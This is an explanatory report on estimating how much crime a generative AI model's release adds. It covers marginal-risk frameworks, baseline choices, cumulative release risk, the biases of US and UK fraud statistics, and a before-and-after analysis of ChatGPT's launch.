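# Estimating How Much Crime a Released Generative AI Model Adds

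## What counterfactual criminal uplift means

Counterfactual criminal uplift is the crime that occurs after a developer releases a generative AI model, minus the crime that would have occurred without the release. Generative models produce text, images, speech or computer code on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them for fraud, hacking, extortion or making sexual abuse imagery. People committed all of these crimes before the models existed, so counting crimes involving AI is a poor way to estimate how much crime a release has added. The question matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can neither monitor how people use the copies nor withdraw them.

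Suppose a fraudster poses as a bank and emails strangers, sending 10,000 messages a month. One recipient in 1,000 falls for it and loses $500, so the fraudster takes $5,000 a month. With a newly released model, the fraudster writes faster and more convincingly, sends 20,000 messages a month and defrauds three recipients in every 2,000. At $500 each, the monthly total rises to $15,000. The release added $10,000 of that, because victims would have lost the other $5,000 anyway. The police could still truthfully report that AI was used in all $15,000 of the fraud. The release added less than $10,000 if the fraudster could have used last year's model, bought ready-made templates or paid somebody to write the messages, and it added nothing if one of those substitutes would have worked equally well.

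Writers on AI policy usually discuss this comparison as marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. The term is prominent in the debate largely because of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Uplift expresses the same difference as a number of crimes rather than as a judgement about what could happen.

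### The formula and its parts

Written out, the estimate is a subtraction:

uplift = harm with the release − harm without the release

In each of the two worlds, harm is a sum over types of crime:

harm = sum of (attempts × success rate × loss per success)

Nobody can observe the second world, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that.

A model can raise any of the three factors. It raises the number of attempts by letting each offender make more of them and by drawing in people who previously lacked the skill or the language. It raises the success rate when personalised messages fool more readers, or when malicious code works that would otherwise have failed. It raises the loss per success if it lets offenders go after richer and better-defended victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled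 these effects for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords) to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They first estimated these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using historical data and case studies. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model with a given level of skill. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts.

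With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario. Losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts expected an unreliable tool to hinder skilled attackers. The falls were probably also partly an artefact, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline data supported. The human experts judged only one scenario, and there they expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline is a world without useful AI, so they estimate the effect of AI as a whole, which is usually much larger than the effect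 of releasing one more model.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. The fraudster's attempts doubled and the success rate rose by half, so the harm tripled. A change in one factor can also affect another. If every fraudster doubles output, recipients grow warier and spam filters catch more, so the success rate falls. An estimate for scams in the United States that scaled up the attempts but kept the success rate constant would be too high. Murray and colleagues count everything in dollars for simplicity, which works well for fraud but badly for sexual imagery. For sexual imagery, an analyst does better to count victims and report the figure separately.

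The sum has to include all types of crime because offenders move between them. If the fraudster switches from email to phone calls in a cloned voice and still steals $5,000 a month, voice-cloning fraud rises by $5,000 but email fraud falls by the same amount, so the uplift is zero. This is displacement, a change in the kind, target or method of crime without a matching change in its total. A researcher who measures only voice-cloning fraud will mistake displacement for new crime.

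AI can also replace older methods within a single type of crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals take up AI, found that until the end of 2025 most users were already skilled, and the tools mostly replaced habits such as pasting in other people's code, checking for errors and consulting cheatsheets. Offenders with little skill gained little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. This kind of AI use can become very common with almost no change in the number of successful attacks.

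Defensive uses count in the formula with the opposite sign. Kapoor and colleagues cite Google's malware-detection service VirusTotal, which uses language models to help explain what a suspicious file does, and work that used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that finds software flaws by feeding programs unexpected inputs. Better defence lowers the success rate of every attacker, including those who don't use a model, so the uplift from a release can in principle be negative. But the defenders' gain also depends on what would have happened without the release. If a security team could have rented an equally good model from another company, the release didn't add that protection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities as uncertain.

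### The choice of baseline

Uplift depends on the baseline, the imagined world "without the release." In one baseline, the developer never releases the model in any form, and offenders use whatever else is available. In another, the developer offers the model only through its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Some misuse gets past these controls, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe. If a model with open weights would add $10 million of harm a month compared with no release, and $7 million of that would have occurred even with server-only access, then the uplift from opening the weights is $3 million a month. The other $7 million comes from the decision to offer the model at all.

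A third baseline is a later release, by the same developer or another. Suppose again that a release adds $10 million of harm a month, and that an equally capable model would have appeared six months later anyway. From the seventh month on, offenders would have had the same help with or without the release, so the uplift is six times $10 million, or $60 million. If an equally capable model would not have appeared for five years, the uplift is sixty times $10 million, or $600 million. The two estimates differ only in the forecast of when an equally capable model would appear.

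Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones point towards the shorter delay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) at 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) at "only several months". On those figures, a developer that published the weights of a leading model would bring offenders' access forward by less than a year. However, these are gaps in general capability, and a model that is unusually good at one criminal task, such as cloning voices, may have no equal for much longer. Even a small chance of a long delay can add a lot to the expected uplift. With a 90% chance that an equal arrives in six months and a 10% chance that it takes five years, the expected uplift is 0.9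 × $60 million plus 0.1 × $600 million, or $114 million, and more than half of that comes from the unlikely case. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut access if the unlikely case comes true, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights.

The calculation also assumes that a substitute cancels the uplift on the day it arrives. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for this. The paper considers a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones, but the same conditions apply to a release. Offenders must know that the other model can help them. They must also be able to switch to it easily, which they may not be if it needs expensive hardware or is awkward to set up. Finally, the two models together must be no more useful for crime than either alone. Williams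 and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an offender can combine them. A well-known model can therefore add crime even when an equally capable but obscure one is already available.

Another developer's release belongs in the baseline only if it would have happened without the first developer's release. If the rival publishes because the first developer did, the rival's model is a consequence of the first release, and the harm it causes counts towards the uplift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how counting such a model in the baseline can lead each company to behave recklessly, in part because it expects its competitors to do the same.

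### The framework behind the current debate

By February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues published their paper, the debate over open models had already produced many studies on misuse, but their findings seemed hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this was because each study covered a different part of the problem under different assumptions. To address this, they proposed six steps adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

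The analyst first names the threat, including who the offenders are and what resources they have. The second step is to establish how much of the harm exists already without open models, and the third is to describe the defences already in place. Only then comes the fourth, the evidence that open models add something to this existing level. The fifth step considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and the sixth states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

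| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images made from photos of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping software; one bot made over 100,000 images |
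| Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for people who report flaws | Takedowns by platforms; little control over the software itself |
| Evidence of added risk | No known malicious use of open models for this purpose | Real incidents; users can tune open models to depict one particular person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Recall is infeasible; action against specially tuned models and against distribution is possible |
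| Main assumption | The balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically | Misuse of models already released will continue |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

The two verdicts differ because of the fourth and fifth rows. In both cases the harm is old and the model cannot be recalled, so neither fact explains the difference.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. The studies dealt with spear-phishing (phishing tailored to one target), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven had incomplete analyses, and most had not clearly assessed marginal risk at all. A typical gap was in research on biological weapons, where a study could show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without testing whether the same information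 was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot by itself establish that open models add risk. It also cannot establish that they add none, which people who quote the finding in favour of openness sometimes leave out.

The low verdict on software flaws is now dated. It rested on the assumption in the table's sixth row, and the models have changed a great deal since. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, a leading model of May 2024 solved 12.5% of the tasks, according to Murray and colleagues, and a leading model of autumn 2025 solved 55%. Benchmark scores don't measure crime, but a judgement about the models of early 2024 shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026 without repeating the analysis.

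The framework quickly became the standard way to pose the question. The US government's 2024 report on open weights used the same comparison, and in January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right test for greater openness. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared their dangerous capabilities with those of models already available, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI retrained its own models for harmful tasks, to imitate what a determined criminal would do, but left the rival models as they were. This probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since criminals can retrain the rivals too, but a safety test should err in that direction. The comparison measured a difference in capability, not how many offenders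 would make use of it.

The framework has been less successful at producing answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an initial framework and still lists the comparison between open models, closed models and other tools as an open question. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release can miss harm that becomes possible later, when other people modify the model and remove its protections, a problem specific to open weights. Kapoor and colleagues had conceded that the six steps cannot settle a release decision, because they do not weigh benefits against harm and cover only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

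### Small steps that accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases compound over repeated releases. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises harm by less than 5% over the level just before it. If five releases each add 4%, all five pass, but harm ends up about 22% above where it started (1.04^5 ≈ 1.22). After eighteen such releases, harm has doubled, even though each one complied with the rule.

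Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive open-weight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Company policies give grounds for this worry. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones, provided that overall risk did not rise meaningfully and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger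 than the other developer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind's framework down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

Under European transport regulation, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A comparative rule like this does not let the permitted risk drift upwards, because it allows no increase at any step. The drift in the example comes from combining a 5% allowance with a baseline that moves up after every release.

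One can keep the comparison but measure from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Measured from a fixed date, the second release in the example is already 8% above the baseline and fails the 5% test, which answers the objection. However, the second developer is then refused for adding exactly what the first was allowed to add. The fixed baseline also gets harder to estimate every year, because offenders, victims and defences all change and no data exist from a 2026 without AI. It is sensible to calculate both figures, since a decision about one release needs the post-AI figure and a judgement about the whole run of releases needs the pre-AI figure. The same paper found that developers are inconsistent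 about which baseline they use, so readers often cannot tell which figure they are getting.

Under either baseline, a percentage increase alone doesn't show how much harm was added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 4% rise in total phishing losses may be a larger harm than a doubling of some rare offence.

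A related problem arises when two equivalent models are released on the same day. If either were removed, offenders would use the other, so each has an uplift of roughly zero, even though the two together may have added a lot of crime. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts still hold every operator liable and drop the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a similar point about laboratories that each run a monthly risk of starting a pandemic and excuse themselves because the others exist. The post objects to institutions using marginal risk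 to justify what they do. This objection does not invalidate the calculation of uplift, but it does show that a developer needs more than a near-zero uplift to establish that its conduct is acceptable.

### AI-involved and AI-caused crime

An AI-involved crime is one in which somebody used AI, whether or not the crime depended on it. An AI-caused crime, or amount of harm, is one that would not have occurred without the AI. Almost everything that is easy to count belongs to the first group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports a marked rise since 2021 in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It also finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime are so limited that it is hard to tell how much AI raises the overall risk. The documented cases include executives who transferred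 millions to fraudsters who used AI. But fraudsters were impersonating company directors by ordinary email long before voice cloning was possible, and some of the same firms might have lost the same money that way.

Crimes that involve AI and crimes that AI causes overlap, but neither group contains the other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* raises the possibility that AI could affect cybercrime most through the job market, if layoffs push skilled programmers into fraud and hacking. If a programmer turned to hacking after losing a job to AI and broke into a company's network without using AI, AI would have caused the crime, but a search of seized computers would find no sign of it. This is still conjecture, but because such crimes are possible, a count of crimes that involve AI is not a safe upper limit on the number that AI causes.

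Causation may also be visible in a total even when nobody can identify it in any single case. The fraudster in the first example had 30 victims in a month with the model and would have had 10 without it. All 30 frauds involved AI, and the release accounts for a net 20 of them. An investigator could read all 30 emails and still be unable to tell which frauds the release added.

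## Crime statistics and surveys of victims

Even if nobody can identify the added crimes individually, they may still show up in the totals. Police forces, consumer agencies and pollsters publish figures on fraud and hacking every year, and one of the largest American series now has a label for AI. But a crime becomes part of a statistic only if the victim notices it and reports it to a body that keeps count, staff there classify it, and somebody publishes the result. Cases drop out at every step, at rates that vary from year to year, so a total can rise or fall while crime stays the same.

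### From a crime to a published figure

Most cases are missing from crime statistics because nobody reports them to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that victims reported 79% of scams to at least one organisation, usually a bank or a payment app, but only 13% to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. Among victims who told nobody, 75% thought a report wouldn't get their money back, and 58% were unsure where to send one.

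Other estimates of how many victims report fraud differ, partly because they count different things. The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies.

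Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, told Congress on behalf of the government's auditors that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur. The FBI's complaint form has no dedicated field for victims to mark a complaint as a scam. When the auditors asked how many complaints from 2023 concerned scams, the FBI had to compile an estimate, which came to about 589,000 complaints with losses of $10.55 billion.

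Crime figures can also go unpublished when the reporting system changes. In December 2025, police in England and Wales replaced their national fraud-reporting service, Action Fraud, with a new one called Report Fraud. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then had to leave recorded fraud out of its July 2026 bulletin, *Crime in England and Wales*, while the police aligned the old data with the new.

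### The FBI's "AI related" label

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* labels 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and they account for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The report's three-year table for victims over 60 shows that the FBI did not record this label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

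An appendix to the report defines the AI label loosely: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime, but the definition does not require anyone to establish that the offender used AI or that the crime depended on it. The report's section on AI gives the impression of a stricter label, because it describes crimes committed with voice cloning, fake profiles and machine-written scripts.

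The label can therefore cover fraud that makes false claims about AI, as well as fraud committed with it. The FTC, for example, has brought cases against companies that lied about how much money their AI products could make for customers. Somebody who loses savings to a fake trading platform advertised as "AI-powered" will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the fraudster used only a website showing invented profits. This is most likely in investment fraud, which accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the labelled losses. The FBI does not say how many of these complaints involve only false claims about AI.

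The label also depends on what victims can see. It appears on 6% of investment complaints but on about 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise (135 of 24,768), in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Language models are well suited to writing such emails, but an accountant who receives a fluent request from a supplier has no reason to mention AI afterwards. The gap may therefore reflect what victims notice more than where criminals use AI.

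The FBI believes that the label misses a lot of crime involving AI. Investment losses labelled as involving AI were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The belief is reasonable, but the gap doesn't support it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

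The tables are also inconsistent. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, yet the AI-related complaints listed by crime type total 13,496, leaving 8,868 unaccounted for. One table lists 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, and another lists 8,712. These discrepancies matter little for judging whether AI-related complaints are common or rare, but they matter more for detecting a small change from one year to the next.

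### What victims can know about AI

In Gallup's survey, 12% of the scams that respondents described included AI or a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a real person), which is higher than the FBI's 2.2%. The two figures could both be right, because they cover different crimes, and Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI's label depends on whether AI comes up in a complaint. The 12% is a share of scams, not of money, so multiplying it by total losses wouldn't give the cost of AI scams. It is also imprecise, because the details come from 472 people whose households had been scammed, and 12% of 472 is only about 57.

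Gallup relied on victims to judge whether AI was used, and warns that they may find it hard to detect. A victim sees the message or hears the voice, but not how the offender produced it. Good English in an email could come from a language model, a template or a fraudster who writes well. Victims cannot see other uses of AI, such as translating replies, sorting a list of targets or writing the code for a fake website. According to the ONS, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Someone who finds a strange payment on a bank statement cannot know whether AI was involved.

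Victims can also suspect AI when none was used. People who have read about voice cloning may suspect it after any convincing call, even one from a skilled human impersonator. Video that does not match the sound may be a deepfake or the result of a bad connection. Blaming AI can also be comforting, because it is less embarrassing to be fooled by a perfect imitation than by an ordinary lie.

Victims can miss the use of AI or wrongly suspect it, and these errors can partly cancel out, which makes a survey look more accurate than it is. Suppose fraudsters used AI in 100 of 1,000 scams. Victims recognise it in 30 of these and wrongly suspect it in 10% of the other 900, which is 90. They therefore report AI in 120 scams, or 12%. That is close to the true 10%, but three-quarters of those reports are mistaken. If the use of AI doubles to 200 scams and the error rates stay the same, victims report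 60 + 80 = 140, a rise of only a sixth. If the use of AI instead stays at 100 but news coverage raises wrongful suspicion from 10% to 15%, they report 30 + 135 = 165, a larger rise than the one caused by doubling actual use. These error rates are invented, but researchers would have to know the real ones, and those would have to be stable, before a trend in victims' answers could be treated as a trend in crime. Researchers who can obtain the messages can run software that detects machine-written text instead of asking the recipients.

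### Reporting rises with the size of the loss

Complaint totals also underrepresent small losses, because victims are more likely to go to the authorities when they lose more money. Gallup found that 3% of scams costing less than $125 reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 11% of those costing $125 to $1,999 and 20% of those costing $2,000 or more.

If 1,000 scams each cost the victim $1,000, about 110 of them reach the federal authorities at the middle rate. If there are again 1,000 scams the next year but each costs $3,000, about 200 reach the authorities. Complaints rise by more than 80% even though the number of scams is unchanged.

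Reported losses also exaggerate the growth in true losses. True losses have tripled, from $1 million to $3 million, and that increase is real harm, which belongs in an estimate of uplift if a model caused it. But reported losses have risen more than fivefold, from $110,000 (110 × $1,000) to $600,000 (200 × $3,000). Someone who looked only at the complaints would overstate the growth in losses and wrongly conclude that the number of victims had risen. The example assumes that people report because of the size of the loss, but those who lose large sums may differ in other ways. Gallup's rates also rest on few cases, since only 59 respondents described a scam that had reached a federal body. The direction of the effect is still plausible.

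Recent growth in reported American fraud losses is concentrated among large losses, which victims report most readily. Losses reported to the FTC rose by nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025, to $15.9 billion, and the FTC attributes this largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Reported losses among people aged 60 and over grew about fourfold between 2020 and 2024, which the FTC also attributes mainly to losses above $100,000. Complaints to the FBI rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, while the losses reported in them rose from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion.

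In 2024 the number of reports to the FTC was stable, but reported losses rose 25%, to $12.5 billion. According to the FTC, the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. AI could explain the higher share if it made scams more convincing, so that more attempts succeeded, but the share could also have risen because people grew tired of reporting failed attempts. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

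The FTC's database takes in complaints from nearly 180 sources, and the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) announced that it had added 70 data sources in 2025. Some of the rise from 2.6 million reports in 2024 to 3 million in 2025 could come from the new sources. The FBI's complaint centre is also a contributor, so adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some losses twice.

Reported losses in the FTC's database rose from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Losses have since grown more slowly in percentage terms. Generative AI may well have contributed to the later growth, but something else was already driving losses up fast.

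### Estimates of the true total

Since most victims never complain to a federal agency, several organisations have tried to estimate how much Americans lose to scams. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who said they had been scammed in 2025 (5.8%) by the adult population (about 267 million) and the average loss ($4,371) to get roughly $68 billion. Half the victims in the survey lost $500 or less, and the average depends heavily on a few who lost tens of thousands of dollars, so the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household, which pulls the estimate down, and did not check what respondents reported. Banks, phone companies and technology firms, including Meta, paid for the study.

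The other approach starts from complaints and scales them up. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost at least $119 billion in 2024, compared with the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The FTC's estimate for the same year, which covers consumer fraud in general, goes as high as $195.9 billion.

| Source | Year | Losses | What the figure covers |
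|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | Fraud that consumers reported to the FTC or its contributors |
| FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | Online crime that people and businesses reported to the FBI |
| Gallup | 2025 | $68 billion ($33–114 billion) | Adults' own losses to scams, reported or not |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2024 | $119 billion | Online scams and crimes, adjusted for under-reporting |
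| FTC | 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Consumer fraud, adjusted for under-reporting |

Scaling up reported losses can overstate the total when victims report large losses more often than small ones. Suppose there are 1,000 scams of $100 and 100 scams of $10,000, which cost $1.1 million in all. At Gallup's rates, victims report 30 of the small scams and 20 of the large ones to the authorities, with losses of $203,000. That is 50 scams out of 1,100, or one in 22. Multiplying the reported losses by 22 gives about $4.5 million, four times the true total. The multiplier is too high for the large scams because one in five of them was reported.

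The Federation has since extended its method to AI. Its update for 2025, as summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026), estimates total losses of $148.2 billion, of which $80.7 billion involved cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion was "AI-enabled fraud". Each of these is about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure, so the Federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to all three. At best, this corrects the AI figure for underreporting. It still counts every complaint that mentions AI as a fraud that AI enabled, and it assumes that victims who never reported would have mentioned AI as often as those who did.

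### The Crime Survey for England and Wales

A victimisation survey asks a sample of the public about crimes they suffered, whether or not they went to the police. Changes in the public's willingness to report crime, or in police record-keeping, therefore do not affect the result. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has run since 1981 and asks people aged 16 and over about the previous 12 months. It has published comparable estimates of fraud and computer misuse (hacking and viruses) since the year to March 2017.

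The survey and the reporting services can give opposite impressions of the same year:

| Year to | Crime | Survey estimate | Offences reported to Action Fraud or its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fraud | Up 31%, to 4.2 million | Down 4%, to 299,046 |
| March 2025 | Computer misuse | Down 32%, to 692,000 | Up 36%, to 55,576 |
| June 2026 | Fraud | Up 11%, to 4.5 million | Up 15%, to 348,944 |
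| June 2026 | Computer misuse | Up 23%, to 817,000 | Up 9%, to 62,241 |

In the year to March 2025, reports of fraud fell and reports of hacking rose, while the survey showed fraud rising and hacking falling. The ONS prefers the survey for trends and warns that recorded fraud is a poor guide because many victims do not report it. In the year to June 2026, the two series moved in the same direction, but the ONS attributes some of the rise in reports to improvements in the new reporting system.

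The survey's estimate of fraud has grown by 34% since the year to March 2017, while its estimate of computer misuse has fallen by 54%, even after the latest increase. Almost all of the growth in fraud is recent. The estimate for the year to March 2024 was 3.2 million incidents, slightly below the 3.4 million of seven years earlier. It rose by a million the following year.

This jump came soon after language models entered wide use, but the kinds of fraud involved give mixed support to the idea that the models caused it. Between 2017 and the year to March 2025, bank and credit account fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, barely changed. All other fraud grew by 88%, from 910,000 incidents to 1.7 million. This category includes fake online shops, bogus investments and advance-fee scams, where persuasion matters and a language model could help. In the latest year, however, the increase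 came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose by 13%. In the year to March 2025, nine in ten such incidents involved no contact between offender and victim. A model could still have helped someone steal the card details earlier, but it can't have persuaded most of these victims to do anything.

Most incidents in the survey are also small. Of the frauds that cost the victim money in the year to March 2025, 70% involved less than £250 and only 1% involved £10,000 or more. Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases. A refunded card payment and the loss of a pension each count as one incident, so the number of incidents could stay flat while a few offenders used AI to take much larger sums. American complaint data are instead biased towards large losses.

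The survey leaves out businesses, children and people who live in institutions such as care homes. It therefore misses ransomware attacks on companies, fraud against company finance departments and the sexual abuse of children, three of the crimes that people worry about most with AI. A separate government survey covers some of these crimes. It found that 19% of businesses had suffered a cybercrime in the year before its 2025–26 round, about the same as the 20% in the previous round.

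Finally, each annual figure covers crimes from almost two years, because each interview covers the preceding 12 months and the interviews are spread over a year. The figure for the year to June 2026, for example, covers crimes committed from July 2024 to May 2026. A model released in the middle of that period would affect only some of the answers.

### What the totals can bound

The total harm from a crime sets an upper limit on how much any release can have added. If Gallup's upper figure is right, AI of every kind added at most $114 billion to what American adults lost to scams in 2025. That limit is of little use, because nobody had suggested an amount near it.

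A tighter limit requires an assumption about how much crime there would have been without AI. Fraud in England and Wales rose by about a million incidents in the year to March 2025. If it would otherwise have stayed level, AI added a million at most. But fraud might have fallen without AI, because more people were taking precautions. The share of survey respondents who said they protected their bank accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, rose from 39% to 48% over the same period. If such precautions would have cut fraud by 200,000 incidents, as much as 1.2 million could be due to AI. Fraud might also have risen by a million for other reasons, and then AI added nothing.

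Totals are better at ruling out extreme claims. The survey finds less than half as much hacking of households in England and Wales as in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has pushed it to record levels. AI could still have added some hacking, because the total might have fallen further without it.

The FBI's $893 million figure for "AI related" crime could be higher or lower than the harm AI caused. It could be too high because AI did not cause every crime that involved it, and some of the victims may not have encountered AI at all. It could be too low because it leaves out victims who did not notice AI or did not complain. The label also doesn't identify the model used. It covers both a voice cloned with a commercial service and a script written with a downloaded model, so even a perfectly accurate figure could not be divided among releases, which is necessary for a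 decision about any one of them.

The crime a model adds may also be too small for the survey to detect. The survey estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2026, against 4.2 million a year earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model that added 100,000 frauds a year in England and Wales would do a great deal of harm, yet the best survey available would probably miss it. Tests for a change after a release date try to detect smaller effects by using data from shorter periods and from groups that the release did not affect.

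## Before-and-after comparisons and natural experiments

Because a release has a date, researchers can check whether crime reports change at that point. The usual method is an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the data before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes after it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this method to look for a change at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They found large jumps in reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams.

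### The break at ChatGPT's release

The addresses come from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report machines that have attacked or probed their networks. The scam reports come from Chainabuse, where the public can report cryptocurrency fraud. Luu and Samuel counted the reports in each week up to October 2023, starting in January 2022 for AbuseIPDB and January 2021 for Chainabuse. They fitted the same equation to both series:

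reports in a week = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × D + β3 × S + error

T is the number of weeks since the data began. D is 0 before the release and 1 after it. S is the number of weeks since the release, and stays at 0 until then. The error is the amount by which the fitted line misses that week's count. The regression then finds the four β values that fit the data best:

| Term | Meaning | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
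|---|---|---|---|
| β0 | Weekly reports at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β1 | Weekly rise before the release | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| β2 | Jump at the release | 1,120,000 (standard error 249,000) | 722 (standard error 155) |
| β3 | Change in the weekly rise after the release | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | +10.2 (p = 0.044) |

The terms with β0 and β1 describe the line that reports followed before ChatGPT. The estimated effect in any later week is the distance from this line, β2 + β3 × S. This assumes that reports would have stayed on the line if OpenAI had released nothing.

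Reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, to about a quarter above the level the earlier trend predicted. This jump is 4.5 times its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Scam reports jumped by 722 a week, to about three-quarters above the predicted level, and the gap then widened by ten reports a week.

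The jump of 1.12 million malicious addresses seems to have faded. Luu and Samuel call the subsequent decline of 16,670 a week trivial beside the jump, but over the 47 weeks to the end of the data it adds up to about 783,000, which leaves only 0.34 million of the jump. The decline is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 8% of the time. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35,300 a week, which would have wiped out the jump within 32 weeks, to a rise of about 2,000 a week.

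How much the jump faded also depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Reports were almost flat after the release, falling by only 2,560 a week (14,110 − 16,670). The gap narrows mainly because the model extends the earlier rise of 14,110 a week for another year in its projection without ChatGPT. If that rise would have stopped anyway, about 1 million of the jump remained after 47 weeks. Eleven months of pre-release data is too little to tell which assumption is better.

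### Other explanations for the jump

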